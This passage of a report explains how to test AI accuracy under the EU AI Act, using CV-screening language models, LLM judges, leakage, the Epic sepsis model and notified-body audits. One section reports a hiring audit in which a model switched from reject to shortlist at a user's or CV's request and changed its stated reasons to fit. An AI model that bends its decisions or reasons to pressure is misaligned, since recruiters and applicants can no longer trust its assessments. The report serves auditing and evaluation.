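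If the tool shows the model several CVs at once, their order can also affect the result. Chen and Xiao avoided this by having the models score each CV alone, which is also the safest design for a product. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared CVs in pairs and randomised their order. Randomising keeps a preference for the first CV from distorting the average score, but doesn't help the applicant whose CV comes second. A firm that compares CVs directly should submit each pair in both orders and report how often the winner changes.

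### Test cases the model has already seen

Suppliers train their models on much of the public internet, which may include public benchmark questions and answers. A model can then score well by recalling the answers, a problem known as contamination. The firm usually can't check for contamination because it can't search the supplier's training data.

Castleman and colleagues avoid contamination by making new test cases. They took 186 current job descriptions and listed the required and preferred qualifications in each. For each job they generated a CV that met exactly the required qualifications, a weaker copy with some of those removed, and a stronger copy with some preferred qualifications added. An auditor using this method knows in advance which candidate is better, without relying on recruiters' past decisions, and can repeat the procedure with new vacancies.

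Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of CV pairs, but a 4% error rate is still high for such clear cases. Larger and newer models generally did better, and all models did worse when the two CVs were more alike. The models also often picked a winner between equally qualified candidates, even though they could have declined to choose.

Claude Sonnet 4 had written some of the test CVs, and language models may favour their own text, so the researchers also used a second model to reduce this effect. They describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because real applicants seldom differ as neatly as the test CVs do.

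The firm could build such pairs from its customers' unpublished vacancies. But each test run sends the pairs to the supplier's servers, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

### Reasons, and the models that grade them

Recruiters will read the tool's reasons when deciding whether to overrule it, so the firm has to test those reasons too. *Can AI Judge You?*, a hiring audit published in November 2026, examined whether a model's decisions and reasons matched the evidence in the CV, including when the user's prompt or the CV contained a request for a different result. In one case, the model switched from "reject" to "shortlist" at a user's request and began to state that the same CV met the requirements. In another, it kept its decision but changed its reasons, a failure that a test scoring only the decision would miss.

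Checking thousands of written reasons by hand is expensive, so developers often use another language model, called a judge. Judges can disagree widely. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models that assessed the same CVs reached different final judgements on 39% of them. The paper treats this disagreement as a realistic imitation of how recruiters differ, but it doesn't show that any of the three models agrees with a recruiter.

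The firm has to measure that agreement itself. Suppose recruiters check 200 reasons and find 20 that the CV doesn't support. The judge also flags 20, but only 10 of them are the same ones. Judge and recruiters agree on 180 of 200 reasons, or 90%, but a judge that never flagged anything would also reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

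Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The firm can also use the sample to correct the judge's later results. The judge detected 10 of the 20 unsupported reasons (50%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 180 sound ones (5.6%). If it flags 15% of the next version's reasons, the true share of unsupported reasons is about (15 − 5.6) / (50 − 5.6), or 21%. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new version, so recruiters should check a new sample at each release. The judge should preferably come from a different developer than the tested model, and the run record should include the judge's version.

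### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier of a hosted model can replace it overnight under the same name. Signatories of the Code of Practice must update their documentation for new versions, but the Code's transparency chapter doesn't require them to warn customers in advance. Schnurr recommends that suppliers announce relevant changes without being asked, since a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't noticed. The firm should have the contract guarantee notice of relevant changes, a fixed version number, and a period in which the old version stays available for comparison.

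The firm also needs its own way to detect changes by the supplier. Every night it could have the tool screen the same 500 stored CVs and compare the decisions with a stored set. If about 3% of decisions normally differ because of randomness, the firm should expect roughly 15 differences, and seldom more than 23. If 40 decisions differ one night, the supplier has probably changed something, and the firm should pause the tool until it has repeated the full test. The firm then has to judge whether the change is a substantial modification, which is difficult if the supplier doesn't reveal what it changed.

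### Tools and several steps

Newer products let the model act as an agent that chooses and carries out several steps itself. A recruitment agent might look up a former employer on the web, check a professional register and then rank the applicant. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules for AI systems also apply to agents. Arthur Cox notes that the draft classification guidelines extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A firm is therefore unlikely to escape Article 15 by dividing the screening among several agents.

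An agent's early mistake can carry through every later step. If the agent confuses two companies with the same name, for example, it may conclude that an honest applicant invented a job. Errors also add up over steps as they do over components. Five steps that are each right 98% of the time give a correct result only 90% of the time, if the errors are independent. Schnurr adds that agents working together can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. He also doubts that a firm could get a written agreement from every website its agent consults, because a website's owner may not know about the agent.

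A practical test records each step and replays stored copies of the web pages, so the firm can repeat the test exactly and find the step where an error began. Testers should also give the agent a page about the wrong person, an empty search result and a register that doesn't respond. Some live runs are still needed because real pages change.

### The questions in the recruitment study

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* deals with almost exactly this kind of tool. Its researchers worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for providers, 58 of them on Article 15. These include:

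- What is the threshold for appropriate accuracy, and how did you identify it?
- If no recognised benchmark exists, how do you justify your own?
- Can the recruiter who oversees the tool understand the declared accuracy?
- Which errors in outside systems could disrupt yours, and how do you detect them during use?
- Which contract terms and technical measures keep accuracy appropriate when the model belongs to someone else?

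The study finds questions about a supplier's closed model the hardest to answer, because the evidence may be a trade secret and the supplier has more bargaining power. It also describes the documentation for firms as too thin for a conformity assessment, and notes that the AI Office hasn't yet published the model contract terms that Article 25 allows it to recommend. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is meant for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, but it is a working document without official status.

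The nightly check of 500 CVs can detect a decline after a model change equally well with an open or a closed model, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The study may therefore be too pessimistic in listing such tests as evidence for open models only. With a closed model, the firm mainly loses the ability to explain a decline, or to run the old version again once the supplier has withdrawn it.

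The checklist also includes a question about whether the provider's benchmark matches standards recognised by the Commission, although Article 15(2) places no such duty on providers. Nobody has yet published a trial of the questions on a working product, and the researchers name such trials as a next step.

### Can general benchmarks show accuracy for hiring?

Suppliers advertise their models with scores on public benchmarks, and a firm might want to include those scores in its technical documentation. The value of these scores depends on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks. Even a valid test of school mathematics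 may not show whether a model can recognise a good warehouse manager.

Even two measures from the same task can rank models differently. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the model with the most stable verdicts put the stronger candidate ahead in only 55.1% of pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best model.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's requirements into technical properties of language models and assigns existing benchmarks to each. The robustness benchmarks include the BoolQ Contrast Set, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, slightly edited so that the correct answer changes. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the suite has about 27 benchmarks and that none of the 12 models its developers tested fully complied with the Act.

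That verdict is hard to interpret, at least for Article 15, because the article judges a system against its intended purpose and a general model has no single purpose. COMPL-AI acknowledges that it uses few benchmarks per requirement and aims for breadth instead of depth in any one field. The mapping is useful as a list of properties that a firm might otherwise forget to test. A good score could help the firm choose between two suppliers, but it can't support a declared accuracy for screening CVs.

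### Reusing the supplier's results

A firm has the most reason to use a supplier's own test results when it could never match the supplier's testing. A large supplier can run millions of tests, has reports from thousands of customers, and knows about weaknesses it hasn't made public. Schnurr accepts that a firm can test its finished system independently, but argues that the supplier's results make this easier and help to trace the causes of poor performance. For example, if the supplier reports that its model reads Hungarian much less reliably than German, the firm knows to collect more Hungarian CVs. Without the supplier's results, hundreds of small firms would each have to discover the same fault.

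But the supplier obtained its results with its own prompts, settings and model version. Chen and Xiao doubled one model's success rate by changing only the prompt format, so the supplier's figure may be far from what the same model achieves inside the tool. Suppliers also have an incentive to publish their best results. A firm that receives only an average can't recalculate it for older applicants or for a particular occupation.

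The firm can reasonably rely on the supplier for facts that don't depend on hiring, such as the maximum length of an input or how often the service was unavailable last year. It can use the supplier's list of known failures to design its own tests. It needs results from the complete tool on realistic applications to support the sensitivity it declares in the instructions for use. If it quotes a supplier's result in the file, it should give the model version, prompt and date beside the result and state whether it has repeated the test.

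## Where does ordinary model testing fall short of what an assessor expects?

Developers test models mainly to decide which version to release. An assessor has to decide whether one particular system meets the legal requirements, usually without having seen its development. A test report that gives developers what they need can therefore leave most of the assessor's questions unanswered.

### What each assessor can examine

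Under internal control, the assessors are the provider's own staff. Annex VI of the Act, which AESIA reproduces in its conformity guide, requires them to check that the quality management system meets Article 17, examine the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and check that development and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It doesn't require them to repeat a test or to be independent of the developers, so they could complete the procedure just by reading documents.

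Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can also demand further tests or run them itself. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, remotely if appropriate. The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request and all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

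If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must explain why in detail. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again. The provider must declare that it has applied to only one notified body, so it can't send the same application to several and choose the most favourable decision. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically, can enter the premises where development and testing take place, and may run additional tests. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the 2026 amendment extends these audits to products under Section A of Annex I, such as the scan software.

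Market surveillance authorities act after a system is on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can work remotely and obtain the documentation they need. They have the same full access to data sets as a notified body. The full text of *Article 74* also lets them see source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

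| | Provider's own assessors | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before sale | Before sale, then periodic audits | After sale |
| Data sets | Whatever the company allows | Full access where necessary | Full access where necessary |
| Tests | No duty to repeat any | Can demand more or run its own | Can test and audit |
| Last resort | – | Trained model and parameters | Source code |
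| If the system fails | Company must not declare conformity | Refuses the certificate | Can order correction or withdrawal |

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation they need for their work, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of national authorities. An equality body investigating the recruitment tool might ask for its results by age group.

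The access rules conflict at one point with the new Article 4a, which bars other parties from accessing sensitive data that a provider processes to detect bias. If a test set includes applicants' ethnicity for that purpose, giving a notified body "full access" would seem to breach Article 4a. The provider should raise this with the notified body before the assessment and keep the group results in a form that doesn't identify individuals.

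### A framework for checking the requirements

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a December 2025 framework by researchers from Luxembourg and Sweden, has the most detailed published list of checks. It divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 checks to verify them. Each check is either a control, which examines an organisation's procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. The framework also records whether each check concerns the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

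Seven of the 66 belong to Article 15. Five are tests: stress testing, drift detection, fault injection, simulated attacks, and a check of whether the model's confidence matches its performance. The other two are controls, which confirm that backup components exist and that a person can take over after a failure.

The only method the framework lists under accuracy is the check on confidence, or calibration, which is weak by itself. In the melanoma screening example, a program that gives everyone a 0.2% chance of having the disease is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. The framework also calls for performance metrics and validation evidence in the technical documentation, but it specifies no metric or threshold. An assessor can use the framework to notice that a kind of evidence is missing, but needs other grounds to judge whether a result is good enough.

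The researchers applied the framework to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries in the resulting table describe completed work, such as tests under heavy simulated traffic and with invented attacks, while others are instructions for later, such as "monitor for changes over time". The table shows that the framework can organise evidence, but it has no entry for fault injection and gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the system would pass.

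Published trials of complete assessments are scarce. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It concluded that the assessment was structured and useful but fell short of the legal procedure, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and none was available. Emotion recognition is also among the biometric systems listed in Annex III, so a provider would currently need a notified body to assess it.

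Spain's regulatory sandbox, the best-known official pilot, has so far published mainly guidance. AESIA's conformity guide explains the procedure with two illustrative cases, an insulin pump and a system that records attendance at work, but doesn't report how a real system performed against Article 15. More results may follow, since every member state must have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others.

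### Better than the last model, on average

Suppose the maker of the scan software hands its notified body a typical development report: "The new model reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,000 held-out scans, against 0.92 for last year's model. We recommend release."

An assessor can't determine from these figures whether the software finds enough tumours at the cut-off that hospitals will use. If the old model finds 82% of tumours at that cut-off and the new one finds 86%, the new model is better but still falls short of a required 90%. Most of the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined made comparisons of this kind.

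The maker can fix this without another test because it has the model's score for every scan. It can use those scores to calculate sensitivity and specificity at the release cut-off, then record both next to the thresholds in its register.

An average can also hide poor results in some conditions of use, as it did for the melanoma tool on dark skin. If the scan software finds 171 of 180 tumours at a large hospital with new scanners but only 12 of 20 at a clinic with old ones, it finds 91.5% overall. If the clinic bought the software because of that figure, it would be relying mostly on results from the hospital's scans.

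Breaking the results down by scanner and site, with the number of cases in each row, takes almost no work if someone recorded where the scans came from. A result of 12 out of 20 on old scanners is enough to rule out declaring 90% for them. If nobody recorded the source, the maker should limit its claim to the conditions it can document, or collect new scans.

### A model without its system or its users

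The 0.94 score comes from a program that read image files directly from a disk. In a hospital, other software compresses and transmits the images, and a radiologist decides what to do with the system's marks. An assessor therefore can't tell from the report how many tumours the hospital would find.

A language model can do well when tested alone and still fail to help its users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used their usual sources. When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated users didn't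 predict this failure either.

The models date from 2024, and the participants were members of the public. Radiologists know far more about their task, so the gap may be much smaller for the scan software. Or the software and the radiologist may do better together than either alone, but a test of the model can't establish which is the case.

The easiest improvement is to run the existing test scans through the complete installed system, up to what appears on the screen. To test how radiologists use the software, the maker could ask ten of them to read the same 100 scans twice, once with it and once without, several weeks apart and in random order. This study would be too small to establish a difference of one or two percentage points, but it could reveal that radiologists dismiss half of the software's correct marks, for example because it produces too many false ones.

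### Thresholds chosen after the results

A development report often omits when the team set the pass criterion. Suppose the engineers lower the cut-off until the software finds exactly 180 of the 200 test tumours, then report that it meets a 90% sensitivity requirement. Because they fitted the cut-off to these tumours, the true sensitivity for new patients is about as likely to be below 90% as above it.

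The choice of metric creates the same problem, because a team that picks the metric after testing will usually find one on which the system looks good.

In either case the pass is weak evidence, and the provider hasn't met the duty in Article 9 to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Backdating a document wouldn't fix this. The provider should describe the old result as exploratory, set the cut-off on tuning data, write down the metric and threshold, and then test once on cases not used in any of these decisions.

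### Leakage from training to test data

Data leakage occurs when information that won't be available in real use gets into training or testing and makes a model look better than it is. Suppose tumour-detection software is tested on scans, and 40% of the tumours in the test set come from patients whose earlier scans were in the training data. If the software finds 99% of the tumours in these patients and 85% in new patients, its measured sensitivity is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 85% = 90.6%. It would pass a 90% threshold, even though hospitals will mostly use it on new patients.

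*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 fields, including medicine and political science, in which researchers had already found leakage. Together, the reviews identified 294 affected papers. The survey can't give the share of all papers with leakage, because it only included fields where someone had looked for it and found it.

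They sorted the errors into eight types. Some are elementary, such as having no separate test set or leaving duplicates across the training and test sets. Others are harder to see. A model may use a feature that reveals the answer, such as a prescription that doctors write only after the diagnosis, or the test set may contain events from before the training period ended.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. In four of them, the researchers had claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four papers contained leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

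Some kinds of leakage do more damage than others. In Fregonara and colleagues' 2026 experiments, choosing between model variants on the test set often mattered less than other sources of variation. Randomly splitting tissue images is more worrying, because many models pick up traces of the medical centre an image came from.

An assessor with access to both the training and the test data can check whether any patients appear in both, which a report that only declares the sets separate does not allow. The provider should run this check first, by listing the patient numbers that occur in both sets. It can then remove those patients from the test results and recalculate the score from the stored outputs. This needs no retraining, but may leave the test set too small. A feature that reveals the answer is harder to fix, because the provider has to remove it and retrain the model.

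### No independent replication

Most development reports come from the team that built the model and use data that team chose. A sepsis model from the health software company Epic shows what an outside test can reveal. The model was in use at hundreds of US hospitals and was supposed to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents gave it an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

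*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

At the cut-off the hospital used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It identified 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model's main purpose was to find patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late, and it found just 183 of them.

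The study covers only one health system, and different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the difference between its figures and Epic's. That uncertainty is a reason to repeat tests elsewhere. A hospital that knew only the developer's AUROC could not have predicted how many alerts the model would raise or how many cases it would miss.

Newer models can also do much worse in a new place, as the 2025 traffic-sign models did on Chinese signs.

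Recalculating the scores from the stored outputs catches programming mistakes, but it can't show whether the result holds elsewhere. To test that, the maker needs at least one hospital that supplied no training or tuning data, and that hospital should choose the scans and establish the correct answers itself. If the maker can't find such a hospital before release, it should say so in the file and limit the declared conditions of use.

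### Results from a different version

The report on "the new model" doesn't identify the software that hospitals will install. Between the test and the release, engineers may have compressed the model for a smaller computer, changed the cut-off or updated an image library. Any of these changes could affect how many tumours the software finds.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes how the Act regulates a system over time through an initial conformity assessment, post-market monitoring and an assessment of substantial modifications. Each of these requires knowing which version of the system it applies to. A notified body's certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, and the provider must report any later change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or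 only a supplement to the certificate.

If nobody can connect the results to the released version, the assessor has to treat that version as untested. The maker could print the tested build's hash in the report and show the installed build's hash on the software's information screen, so a hospital or inspector can compare them. If they differ, or the old report has no hash, the maker has to repeat the test on the released version.

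### Do audits reward paperwork?

All these repairs produce more documents, and critics worry that companies will get good at paperwork instead of building good products. The best evidence comes from the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse, which secretly filled implants with industrial silicone for years. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system. According to *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (EU Court of Justice, 2017), it made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never examined the implants or the company's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

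AI assessments could also end up checking documents more than the product itself. A checklist for Article 15 from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has four yes-or-no items: whether accuracy is documented, whether robustness reports exist, whether cybersecurity evidence exists, and whether there is an alert system. A bad product could pass all four. The assessor still has to judge the harder questions, such as whether the thresholds suit the intended use. In the Luxembourg and Swedish framework, only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, though the share is much higher for Article 15.

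*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) defends examining a company's organisation. It argues that a single inspection of a learning or opaque system is inconclusive because the system's behaviour may change or be hard to predict. An assessor therefore has to know how the company detects and handles such changes, and has to return to see whether it follows its own procedures. The paper also calls for tests of the system itself, and criticises the Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendment because it would have allowed some assessments without such tests. The adopted text largely meets both demands because it kept the testing powers and added the audits.

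All four work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks assessors' competence and so has some stake in their work. The article states that its views are not necessarily the body's. Their reply is convincing for systems that go to a notified body. It doesn't help with the recruitment tool, because internal control involves no outsider and, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, no continuing surveillance of the quality system. They also note that other scholars object to private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

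Even the stronger procedure, in Annex VII, permits but doesn't require additional tests during later audits, and it has no rule on unannounced visits. The implant scandal exposed this weakness, and EU medical device law has required unannounced visits since then. The scan software will therefore face them, but a face-recognition product may not.

An assessor can rerun a random sample of the tests to check whether the provider's file makes the product look better than it is. Suppose a provider has altered 10% of its stored outputs. If the assessor picks 50 scans at random, runs them through the release version and compares the results with the stored outputs, the chance that the sample includes no altered outputs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The check takes little time, but it can't detect a badly chosen test set or a wrong label.

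Product liability gives companies another reason to care about performance. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking, which a product carries after its conformity assessment, doesn't protect the provider if the product is defective.

### The cost for small providers

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These estimates look low for a system that needs carefully labelled test data. If two radiologists each label 2,800 scans at five minutes per scan, they need about 467 hours in total. At €100 an hour, the labelling costs nearly €47,000, excluding the cost of collecting the scans, settling disagreements and paying a notified body.

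That cost depends on the accuracy claim and how common the condition is, and company size hardly affects it. A firm with ten employees needs to test on as many tumours to support a 90% claim as a firm with 10,000. Besides the simplified technical documentation, the 2026 amendment lets small companies without partner or linked enterprises simplify parts of their quality management system, but neither change reduces the number of test cases they need.

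Sandboxes may help more, because a company can develop and test its system there under an authority's supervision. The amendment also lets makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The original Act provided for such testing only for Annex III systems. Small firms could reduce the cost further by sharing a protected test set and having an independent hospital or laboratory run the tests. They would have to agree on the intended use first, and no single set would suit all their products.

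A provider with little money should start with fixes that reuse existing results, such as adding the release cut-off, a breakdown by condition and a check for shared patients. It should spend what remains on one independent site before adding more cases from a hospital it already knows.

### Too few assessors

Even a provider with a good file may have to wait for a qualified assessor. Assessing the scan software requires an understanding of medical devices, statistics and machine learning, and few people know all three. The European network of accreditation bodies recommends that assessors working under Annex VII of the Act be accredited to EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products. This is meant to ensure that they can judge the technical system as well as the paperwork.

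Governments have been slow to set up the offices that appoint and supervise assessors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI medical devices. Germany's upper house cleared the national law only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. TÜV-Verband called for designation procedures to be set up quickly.

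The amendment is meant to shorten the queue. Notified bodies that already assess products under Section A of Annex I can assess the AI requirements too, if their sector's authorities have checked that they meet certain conditions, including on expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before Article 15 applies to these products. Where sector law allows it, a single application covers both designations. These rules reduce duplicated paperwork, but they don't give assessors the skills to find leakage in a data set.

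A shortage of notified bodies also limits how far the law can extend third-party assessment. The Commission may require notified bodies to assess more Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, but it has to consider whether they have enough capacity. As long as they don't, most providers of these systems will go on assessing themselves, even if internal control proves ineffective.

The demand for AI assessments of medical devices may still change. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the device rules. TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such tests, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.
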